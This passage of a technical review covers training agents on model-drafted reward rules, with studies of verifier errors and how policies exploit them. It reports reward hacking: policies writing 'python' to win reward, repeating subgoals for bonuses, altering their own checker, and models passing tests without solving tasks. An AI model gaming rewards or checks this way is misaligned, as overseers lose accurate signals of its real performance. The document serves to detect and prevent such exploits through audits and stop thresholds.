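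### Setting up the trial runs

These studies used small networks that control robots, grid-world agents or similar systems. None trained a language-model agent on drafted rules, so their settings are at best starting points for training one.

**Probe length.** With probes of 300 episodes, one of three DoorKey-8×8 runs failed completely. On KeyCorridor, average success was 40% with probes of 500 episodes and 100% with 800, but again with only three seeds. A developer who has a training run from a similar task can check when success began to rise in it and make the probe longer than that.

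The number of rollouts also limits what a probe can detect. A sixth of the WebShop training by Xie and colleagues, the same share as 500 of 3,000 episodes, would be about 133 rollouts. At a success rate of 62%, the standard error would be at least 4 percentage points. Such a probe could detect a policy that had stopped buying anything, but not a 4.6-point difference between two rule sets. It could also miss exploits that appear late in training, like the one in the train puzzles.

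**Number of drafts.** Three is a reasonable start if about half the drafts work. If only three in ten do, eight drafts give a 94% chance of at least one good one. The first few probes can give a rough estimate of this proportion. For a fixed number of drafts, the split between first attempts and revisions seems to matter little. With 16 drafts in total, the 2026 comparison found no difference on seven of ten tasks, but a single round of 16 did worst on the other three, which were harder. So it makes sense to begin with a few independent drafts and revise the best one if none is good enough.

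**When to stop.** Wang, Tang and colleagues stop revising at 95% success or after three rounds. On a task where 95% can't be reached, it makes more sense to stop when revision no longer helps. Yang, Zhou and colleagues consider a search finished when the score has stayed the same for at least two rounds and neither new terms nor new weights improve it. If the drafting model starts changing only numbers, a numerical search over the weights will probably make better use of the remaining runs.

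The winning draft's probe score will usually be too high, because the best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. Before freezing the rules, the developer can get a fairer estimate by running one more probe with a new seed, on tasks not used in the selection.

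## Watching the full training run

During the main run, the rules stay fixed while the policy keeps changing. An error that was too rare to notice in the trial runs may spread or stay rare, depending largely on whether the policy can repeat whatever triggers it.

### Random and systematic errors

A random error affects correct and wrong rollouts at fixed rates, whatever they contain, while a systematic error depends on something in the rollout, such as a format, a keyword or an extra trip to the sink. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction because a policy can learn to seek out or avoid a systematic error, but a random error has no trigger to learn.

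Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, write the effect of random errors as follows. Let *r*\* be 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, and let *r̃* be the reward that the rules give. With a false-positive rate ρ⁺ and a false-negative rate ρ⁻, the average reward is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the first term, so only the factor *J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ matters. If the rules reward 20% of wrong rollouts and reject 30% of correct ones, *J* is 0.5, and correct rollouts stand out half as much as they should. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives how the probability *p* of a wrong answer then changes under GRPO:

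$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except *J* is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if *J* is positive and more common if it is negative.

Experiments fit this only roughly. Gupta and Joshi report one in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of math questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%, although *J* was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, with a fixed training length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 31 points.

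Fixed rules are deterministic, so their errors are systematic unless the simulator or a time limit behaves unpredictably. The reassuring results about random error therefore apply to fixed rules only when the policy cannot exploit the errors.

### What a repeatable error does

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a checker for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps. At each step, the model attempted 64 new problems four times each. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

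| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors, at rates of 20% or 50% | Slower learning, mostly with a similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
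| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

The policies learned to avoid the false negatives. When the checker rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that misled the language detector. When the checker instead gave false positives for near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rollouts then earned the same reward, and learning stalled.

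The two keywords affected accuracy differently because they came with different behavior. With "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and then solved the problem mostly as before. With "python", it wrote code that it could not run and gave an arbitrary number as the output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker.

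To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*. They take the set *S*<sub>t</sub> of attempts that contain the trigger and average the advantages *A*\* that a perfect checker would have given them:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A^*_i$$

A positive value means attempts with the trigger are better than average. If a trigger was common at the start and had a negative value, accuracy collapsed. Common triggers with a positive value tended to make accuracy level off. Rare triggers with a negative value faded, while rare ones with a positive value could spread along with the correct behavior.

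A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how good the trained policy will be. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer errors at first than when they accepted both sides, but the policy ended up worse, apparently because it learned to guess consistently too high or too low. A developer can calculate the conditional advantage for an exploit from a few hundred labelled rollouts, but only if someone already suspects that exploit.

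### Errors in one task and errors in all of them

False positives can also be nearly harmless. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks with each of two rewards. One came from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs pass. The other came from about 105 extra tests per task. Each version ran for 400 steps with five seeds, and Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

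The model trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward, but on new tasks it scored only 0.20 points lower than the other model, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on that gap. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that about 48% were actually wrong. In most of the others, the extra tests or the set-up was at fault. The weak tests therefore did reward bugs, but the share of rewards that went to bugs did not grow. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other model families, although the check was sensitive enough to rule out a modest rise in only one of them.

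The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and there was no common trick to learn. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a possible explanation for why some false positives spread and others don't. They trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems with only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every answer's probability exactly. The checker accepted one wrong answer per problem. The versions of the experiment ranged from each problem having its own wrong answer to all 64 sharing the same one, while the checker's error rate stayed the same.

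Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, this share was 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, and 16% when the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. The problems share the model's parameters, so when the rules for 63 problems reject an answer, training makes it less likely on the 64th as well. If the rules for all 64 accept it, there are no rejections to make it less likely. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model.

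The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%. Half of them ended below the starting level. With a larger learning rate, the shared answer took over in all ten runs. The model was also far smaller than any practical policy.

In a further test, Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared error and 90.9% after removing the scattered ones. At the larger learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The checker's reward stayed above 0.97 in every case, so it didn't reveal the lower accuracy.

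Zhang's weak tests had different gaps in different tasks, but a rule set for a family of household tasks has the same gap in all 200 games, which makes it more like the shared wrong answer. If the round trip away from the sink earns reward in one game, it probably does in most of them. So the mild result for weak tests offers only limited reassurance to someone training on drafted rules.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

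In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of faulty checker on a task where they could also calculate the true score of every rollout. In this task, a program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The policy, a four-billion-parameter model, has to name the features that caused the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could work out which features caused each decision.

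The policy scored 0.731 before reinforcement learning. The table shows its true score on new programs after 150 steps. Where two numbers appear, each is from a different training seed.

| Checker | True score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Works from a program with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read which features the answer names | 0.865 |
| Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
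| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.641 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Ignores superfluous features | 0.692 |
| Rewards any list sufficient to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The checker in the last row gave a score of 0.940 in the run that ended with a true score of 0.667. It did not penalize naming too many features, so the policy learned to list nearly all of them, in one case eight where three were enough. The answers did not get longer, so a check on length would have missed this.

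The missing rule did no visible harm. Deleting a rule changed between 2% and 10% of all decisions, depending on the rule, and the checker's scores were much too low. But the checker still nearly always ranked the better of two explanations higher, which matters more to GRPO than the level of the scores. A missing reward rule could do far more harm. If the household rules omitted the check that the mug is in the sink, failures would rank alongside successes.

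The researchers summarise the damage in one formula:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u$$

Damage is the loss in true score compared with exact rewards, *s* is the probability that the checker prefers the worse of two explanations, and *u* is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differ. The fitted β was 1.81 for checkers that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. At the same rate of ranking mistakes, checkers that score too high therefore did 2.3 times as much damage as those that score too low.

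They repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings, and the ratio was 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The loss from the last checker in the table was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and they could not explain why. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. Even the direction may differ for random errors, since Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school math in which false negatives did more harm.

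### When an imperfect scorer is good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic about live judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using judges that varied widely in price. Three leading models then graded the results. Models trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as judge scored, on average, within 1.0 point of those trained with the best judge and achieved 95% of the possible improvement. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the leading models. An even cheaper judge came within 2.7 points on average, but fell 6.2 points short on one medical test.

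They picked these two options after seeing the results, so a developer choosing a judge in advance might do worse. Some cheap judges also failed. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B agreed with the leading models about equally well on a hard medical test, with F1 scores of about 0.76. Training an eight-billion-parameter policy with Gemma 4 26B as the judge worked well, but training with Qwen3-8B left the policy worse than before.

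These findings are compatible with the collapses if the type of error matters more than the rate, as Gupta and Joshi conclude. An imperfect scorer can be good enough if it usually ranks better rollouts higher and its mistakes don't share a trigger that the policy can produce. It becomes dangerous when one easy behavior earns reward across many tasks and interferes with doing them. Plesner and colleagues did not separate their judges' errors by type, so their data can't confirm this explanation.

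The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training study that examined errors in checkers for agents. Someone training a household agent has to extrapolate from arithmetic, short programs and explanations, so they have good reason to watch the run closely.

### What to log

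The training logs alone are not enough to tell whether rollouts were rewarded correctly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this for checkers that accept or reject. Suppose that in one world every accepted rollout is correct, and in another a tenth of them are wrong. If the checker gives the same verdicts in both, training produces the same rollouts, rewards and updates. A program that reads this record can't tell the two worlds apart without some outside knowledge of what counts as success.

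The developer should therefore measure success on tasks that the policy doesn't train on, using a measure that isn't part of the reward. Zhang's 8.37 extra points of reward came with no matching gain on new tasks, so training reward would have been a misleading measure of progress. For the household agent, separate code could check the final position of every object in 200 unused games and count the steps and any objects left on the floor. If success is around 85%, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a fall of two or three points between checkpoints is weak evidence of a real decline.

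The log should record each reward term separately, along with how many times it was given in each rollout, because a growing bonus can offset a falling terminal reward in the total. In the explanation task, the clearest sign of trouble was the number of features named, which rose from 5.1 to 8.6 in one run. The equivalent in the household task would be the number of subgoal bonuses per rollout. Placing a mug involves four subgoals, so a fifth bonus means the policy has repeated a subgoal.

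Another useful figure is the share of groups in which all rollouts get the same terminal reward. The checker that looked only at the stated decision gave no usable signal in 137 of 150 training steps, because every answer contained the right decision. Under the household rules, the penalty for each step means that rollouts of different lengths never have equal total rewards. This would hide the problem, so the developer has to compare the terminal rewards alone.

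Reading the highest-scoring rollouts is the quickest way to find a loop. The direct solution to the mug task earns 7.68, so a rollout that earns 12 needs an explanation. But exploits that earn no more than a legitimate success won't appear at the top of the list, and estimating how common exploits are requires a random sample of rollouts.

### Auditing a random sample

The formula for the chance of getting at least one working draft also gives the chance that an audit includes at least one exploit. If 2% of the rewarded rollouts are exploits, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup>) of including at least one.

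| Share of rewarded rollouts that are exploits | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The formula assumes that the developer draws rollouts at random from all tasks. This matters because exploits tend to cluster in certain tasks. In Zhang's experiment, 46% of the rewarded programs on tasks flagged by a check before training were false positives, compared with 2% on the rest. Suppose exploits make up half of the rewarded rollouts on 4% of tasks and never occur elsewhere, for an overall rate of 2%. An audit of ten rollouts from each of 15 tasks also covers 150 rollouts, but has only a 46% chance of including an affected task.

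The auditor also has to recognise the exploit. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. An agent had to match orders with delivery records and could see its score, which was the share of orders marked complete. It could cheat by dropping difficult orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. Kezendirane replayed each of 60 episodes to establish what had happened, then undid the suspicious actions to see whether the score fell.

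With one prompt, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model caught 4 of 14 attempted exploits and flagged none of the 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it caught 13 exploits but also flagged 20 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 exploits and flagged 1 honest failure. If 2% of rollouts contain exploits, an auditor that misses as many as Gemini did needs a sample of about 232 rollouts for a 95% chance of catching at least one, compared with 149 for an auditor that misses none.

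Gemini's instructions didn't mention the trick of adding easy, unrelated orders to the list to raise the percentage. It flagged none of 30 episodes in which the agent did this, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly. A simple two-rule program caught all 14 known exploits, with one false alarm. This suggests using code to catch exploits that someone has already found and the judge to look for new ones. A person should read the judge's descriptions as well as its verdicts.

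The share of exploits can change during training, so one audit at the start isn't enough. Ten audits of 150 rollouts each would cost about $1 to $27 at the judge prices given earlier. A person spending two minutes per rollout would need five hours for each audit, so they might check a smaller sample along with everything the judge flags.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

While reward is rising, it is tempting to explain away a bad sign. Thresholds set before the run make this harder. No study has established good values for agents, but these could be a starting point for the household run:

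| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 200 unused games | 8 points below the best checkpoint, twice in a row | Stop and return to that checkpoint |
| Repeated subgoal bonuses | More than 1% of rollouts | Pause and read those rollouts |
| Groups with equal terminal rewards | More than 80% for 20 steps | Pause and check for tasks that are too easy, impossible or wrongly scored |
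| Random audit of 150 rewarded rollouts | 3 or more exploits | Pause and look for a common cause |

An audit would reach the alarm threshold 98% of the time if 5% of rewarded rollouts were exploits, and 4% of the time if only 0.5% were. At the lower rate, the chance of at least one alarm in ten audits is about a third. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone discards the run.

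An exploit that disappears may come back. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a policy could alter its own checker. Early attempts failed and became rarer, but later ones succeeded and became the dominant behavior. Results also vary by chance. With one live judge, five of ten training runs on the same math problems collapsed. A rule set that survived one run may still be exploited in the next, so later runs need watching too.

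### Correcting the policy with audited rollouts

Besides raising an alarm, audits can guide training through a method that *Verifier Errors in RLVR* calls projected audit correction. Let *p*<sub>G</sub> be the probability that the policy produces a correct accepted answer and *p*<sub>H</sub> the probability that it produces a wrong accepted one. Ordinary training follows the gradient *g* of their sum. The audits provide an estimate of the gradient of *p*<sub>H</sub> alone, and moving against that gradient makes exploits less likely. But the same parameters also produce correct answers, so this step could make those less likely too.

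The method therefore removes the part of the step that would change overall acceptance:

$$u=-\lambda\left(I-\frac{g\,g^{\top}}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right)\nabla p_H$$

Here *u* is the correction added to the normal update, λ sets its strength and *I* is the identity matrix. For a very small step, *u* doesn't change *p*<sub>G</sub> + *p*<sub>H</sub>, so any probability it removes from the exploits goes to the correct answers. If the auditor checks only some rollouts, each exploit found is weighted by one over the chance that its rollout was selected, so it counts four times when a quarter of rollouts are audited.

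The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B with a digit-replacement task. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when only a quarter were.

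The theory assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, but many drafted checkers do. It also assumes that the audits are accurate and cover the exploits the policy uses, and that the checker and the mix of tasks stay fixed. Real updates are not infinitely small, so they may not keep the balance exactly.

The method also needs many audits. If the household policy earns the success reward in 80% of 4,000 rollouts, auditing a quarter of the rewarded rollouts means 800 audits per pass. A sample of 150 rollouts containing three exploits would give a very noisy estimate of the gradient. If a language model does the auditing, it becomes a live judge again, and the policy can learn to exploit its weaknesses.

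A simpler approach is to replace the faulty checker with a reliable one on some steps. When Egashira and colleagues did this on every tenth step, the policies whose accuracy had levelled off mostly recovered. They needed the reliable checker on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct answers.

### Changing the rules mid-run

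If an audit finds an exploit in fixed rules, repairing the exploited rule changes what the reward curve measures. Suppose the first version of the household rules rewards every return to the sink, and the second rewards it only once. The score of a rollout with 13 round trips falls from 14.57 to −1.03, while the direct solution earns 7.68 under both versions. The average reward may therefore drop sharply when the rule is repaired, even though the policy has not changed.

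GRPO can handle the change if one version of the rules scores each whole group. With PPO, the second network's reward predictions will be wrong until it adapts. The policy may still tend to make round trips, so it makes sense to resume from a checkpoint saved before the exploit became common.

Once the developer repairs the reward rules partway through a run, that run is no longer a repeat of one without the repair. To compare training methods or random seeds, the developer has to restart every run in the comparison with the repaired rules. A developer who only wants a working agent can continue the run and report the step at which the rules changed.

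The rules, the tracker, the simulator and the task list each get a version number, and the software stores these numbers with every rollout, along with the commands and the simulator's replies. With this record, the developer can rescore the old rollouts with the new rules after a repair and draw one reward curve for the whole run. The independent success test should not change at the same time, so that at least one measure stays the same throughout the run.

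In the system that Xie and colleagues built, the policy reads the tracker's record before each command, so it might have acted differently with a corrected record. If the developer changes the tracker, rescoring old rollouts doesn't show how the policy would have behaved. The developer has to run the saved checkpoints again with the new tracker.

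## Writing rules for thousands of tasks

An engineer can read the rules for five families of household tasks in a day or two. A developer training a general assistant may have thousands of tasks with little in common, and then nobody will read most of the rules.

Drafting thousands of rule sets is cheap. PAJAMA's drafts cost nine cents per program, and at that rate 1,000 would cost $90. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a pipeline that built 32,079 programming tasks from 3,617 code repositories without manual verification.

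Human checking takes far more work. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised a collection of 731 programming tasks and had to repair or retire 480 of them. This took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours, or about 33 minutes for each of the 731 tasks, even though AI agents did some of the auditing. At that rate, checking 32,079 tasks would take one person roughly ten years.

### Rules for 13,000 prompts

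Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of drafted rules for open-ended work in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They collected about 13,000 prompts: 5,000 with explicit instructions, 5,000 writing assignments and 3,000 requests for help with a decision. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a rubric (a weighted list of criteria in English) for each prompt. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, looked for requirements that code can check and wrote a short Python program for each. The programs could use only surface properties such as length, the number of paragraphs, required or forbidden words, and format.

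The rest needs a live judge. During training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B marks each criterion in the rubric as met, partly met or missed (1, 0.5 or 0), and the weighted average is the rubric score *s*<sub>r</sub>. The judge also grades the whole answer, which gives *s*<sub>g</sub> on a scale from 0 to 1. The code score *s*<sub>c</sub> is the share of the prompt's *n* programs that the answer passes. The reward is:

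$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2+\alpha} & \text{if } n > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{s_r + \alpha s_g}{1+\alpha} & \text{if } n = 0 \end{cases}$$

The weight α falls from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps. For prompts with a checkable requirement, code therefore supplies a third of the reward at first and half at the end. The judge supplies the whole reward for all other prompts.

All four models that they trained improved. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, two for following instructions and three for writing and chat.

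| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32.3 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.4 | 60.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 63.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.7 | 65.4 |

To find out what the code contributed, Weng and colleagues trained the first of these models again with parts of the reward removed.

| Reward | IFEval (instructions) | IFBench (instructions) | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
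| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall grade | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall grade and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

Code added 3.5 and 2.0 points on the two instruction benchmarks, more than a quarter of the total gain there. On WritingBench it added 0.9 points, a tenth of the gain. The figures are averages of three runs, apparently three evaluations of one trained model, so a difference of 0.9 could be chance. Very little of what makes writing good seems to fit into rules that code can check, so a developer who dropped the judge could still reward the right word count but not most other qualities of good writing.

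Keeping the judge slowed training. An average step took 449 seconds, compared with 313 seconds with a rule-based reward, and the judge ran on 16 additional graphics cards. A faster judge cut the average step time to 337 seconds.

The code also made the reward more consistent. Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with 16 answers each and scored every answer ten times. The top-ranked answer passed all of its prompt's programs in 48.0% of cases without code in the reward and 69.5% with it. But the same programs contributed to the reward and defined success, so even a program that miscounted paragraphs would have looked like an improvement.

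Before training, each program only had to run once on a test input without crashing. If it crashed, the model rewrote it up to three times, and the system discarded programs that still failed. Running without a crash doesn't mean the verdicts are right, and the same was true of the generated shopping tracker.

### Choosing a scorer for each task

In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent powered by GPT-5 decides how to score each training question. The system keeps a library of scoring tools, which starts with one general reward model. If no tool suits a question, the agent adds one. It either downloads a specialized reward model from the public repository Hugging Face or writes a Python program, for example to extract a final number and compare it with the reference answer.

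They trained two models on about 11,000 questions in mathematics, programming, translation and chat. The table gives average scores over all the benchmarks.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5 as live judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| Scoring methods that people chose for each field | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

Eighty training steps with RLAR took 23.7 million tokens and 72 hours of GPU time, compared with about 120 million tokens and 288 hours with the GPT-5 judge.

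Part of Qwen's gain probably comes from learning the answer format. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 32% to 94%. With three ordinary reward models, the same score fell to zero because the policy began to mark its answers in another dataset's format, so the score evidently depends heavily on formatting. The advantage over the GPT-5 judge is small, and confirming it would take repeated training runs.

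Feng and colleagues also tested which parts of their system mattered. Without the written programs, math and programming scores dropped sharply. When the system picked tools from the finished library at random, results got worse on almost every benchmark. With thousands of tasks, attaching a correct rule to the wrong task can also cause errors.

RLAR doesn't meet the definition of fixed reward rules, because its library can grow during training and chat tasks still need neural reward models. A developer could get closer by assigning a tool to every task before training and then freezing the library. Someone would still have to check the assignments, because the agent relies on descriptions that the reward models' makers wrote. Feng and colleagues warn that a misleading description could fool the agent.

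### How often large collections contain errors

The best-studied collections consist of programming tasks, where automatic tests decide whether a solution passes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 such tasks, in which a model has to fix a reported problem in real software. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the collection in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on a second review, of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions that didn't use a particular implementation. One test file, for instance, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task, so correct fixes without a function of that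 name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that wasn't in the task description. One such task had tests for three bugs but described only one.

A strong model had found these tasks difficult, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole collection. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full 500, even though three experts had reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken.

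Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for the opposite error, wrong solutions that pass. Three of the audits covered solutions in public training data that had passed their tests. Rajan ran each one alongside the correct fix, and language models then judged whether any difference in behavior was a mistake.

| Training data | Passing solutions compared | Judged wrong |
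|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

No person labelled these cases, and the comparison can miss errors. A second model reviewed the SWE-smith cases and confirmed 56 of the 60 wrong fixes, but it also marked another 32 as wrong, so the true rate of wrong fixes there could be above 10%.

The share of tasks that would accept a wrong solution is higher than the share of wrong solutions in the data, because an attacker deliberately searches for gaps. When Claude Sonnet 4 tried to pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving them, it found a passing fix that behaved differently from the official one on 22% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one on 58%. Some of these fixes may be legitimate alternatives. Counting only differences on cases that the problem report describes, the figures were 8% and 22%. Both models had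 seen part of the official fix, which a policy in training would not. Still, a stronger policy may find gaps in a rule set that a weaker one missed.

Rajan sampled 100 tasks from Dan and colleagues' revised collection and found that 23 still had exploits despite the 404 hours of repair work.

People wrote many of the tests in these collections, so the rates don't apply directly to drafted rules. Tests that a model writes may be worse. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests to block known exploits, and of the 105 that gave a pass or fail result, 65 rejected the official fix. The causes included wrong import paths and a check that required the opposite of the documented behavior. Rajan also cites a study in which only 9% of test suites written by language models both accepted the correct fixes and rejected the incorrect ones.

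Generated environments also contain errors. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports an audit of 720 tasks on websites built for training agents. In the raw environments, 12.4% of tasks marked as feasible were impossible. Automatically finding and repairing defects reduced this to 2.3%.

### A thousand rule sets

None of these audits gives the defect rate for drafted agent rules, so the following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a developer has *N* = 1,000 rule sets, a share *q* = 5% of them are defective, and a review of every set catches a share *c* = 80% of the defects. The number of defective sets that remain is:

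$$N\,q\,(1-c) = 1000 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 10$$

At half an hour per set, close to the rate for SWE-Bench Pro V2, the review would take 500 hours. At $100 an hour, it would cost $50,000, more than 500 times as much as the drafting. If 20% of the sets were defective and the review caught half of those, 100 defective sets would remain.

The ten that remain are also hard to find, since a second check of 100 randomly chosen sets would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Their effect depends on the defect. If each of them rejects every correct attempt at its own task, the policy learns little from 1% of the tasks. If they all reward the same easy trick, training reinforces that trick on ten tasks.

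### One mistake in many tasks

The calculation gives an average. If defects were independent, the actual number would be close to that average. Out of 1,000 sets, about 50 would be defective before review, with a standard deviation of 7. But rule sets are rarely independent, since many come from the same template and one model may have written all of them.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) shows how a mistake in a template can spread to the tasks built from it. AppWorld simulates everyday apps and builds three tasks from each template. In one template, the agent has to request money from colleagues who haven't paid for a dinner. The tests check that each colleague received the right request, but they don't count the requests, so an agent that sends someone the same request twice passes. All three tasks had this gap, as did all three tasks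 from a template for adding songs to a queue. At least three published training methods used the dinner tasks, and each would give full reward to an agent that sent the double request.

WorkArena, a set of office tasks in a browser, had a bug in code that several forms share. A script on the page records when the agent changes a field it should have left alone, but submitting the form loads a new page and erases the record. When Abrich called the scoring program once after submission, it passed all 36 runs that contained an unrequested entry, across 12 fields.

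Suppose that the 1,000 hypothetical rule sets come from 20 templates with 50 tasks each, and that each template has a 5% chance of a defect that all its tasks inherit. The expected number of defective sets is still 50, but the standard deviation is now 49. There is a 36% chance that no set is defective and a 26% chance that at least 100 are. If a reviewer examines the templates and catches 80% of the defects, the chance that no set is defective rises to 82%. In the other 18% of cases, at least 50 tasks share the same defect.

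Separate templates don't remove the problem if one model drafts them all, because it may repeat the same mistake in each one. In the part of Weng and colleagues' data with explicit instructions, 1,954 of the 8,887 checkable requirements concern the number of paragraphs. If the drafting model habitually wrote programs that counted every line break as a new paragraph, hundreds of them could reject correct answers. There is no evidence that this happened, but running each program once would not have revealed it.

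Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence. Correlated errors can also harm training more than scattered ones, as they did in the multiplication experiment.

### Where to spend the checking

A reviewer with limited time can start with the rule sets most likely to be wrong. The table compares several review plans for the 1,000 hypothetical sets, assuming that defects are independent, that reviewing a set takes half an hour, and that the engineer catches 80% of the defects in any set examined.

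| Plan | Engineer hours | Defective sets left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 |
| 200 sets at random | 100 | 42 |
| The 200 riskiest sets, if they contain 35 of the 50 defects | 100 | 22 |
| 135 sets that a model flags | 68 | 18 |
| Every set | 500 | 10 |
| Every set twice, if the second reviewer catches 80% of what the first missed | 1,000 | 2 |

**Review by risk** needs a warning sign that is easy to check. Zhang sampled solutions from the untrained model and flagged tasks where a solution passed the ordinary tests but failed a larger set. False positives were far more common on the flagged tasks. For agent rules, warning signs could include a bonus with no limit on repetition, or a task on which every sampled attempt gets the same terminal reward. When rule sets share templates, the reviewer should also look at one or two tasks from each template before reading more from any one template.

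The most careful human review is only practical for a small number of rule sets. *POSEIDON* (2026), which generates science tasks from code repositories, has three auditors with research experience examine each environment. They decide independently and don't see the automatic verdict at first, so one auditor's mistake is less likely to spread to the others.

**A second model** can review every set at little cost. The fourth plan assumes that it flags 40 of the 50 defective sets and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. Its verdict should determine which sets a person examines, but it shouldn't be final. In one of Rajan's experiments, a language model reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight faulty tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* found that a single reading by a model caught more defects than fixed checks did, but also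 led to more unnecessary repairs.

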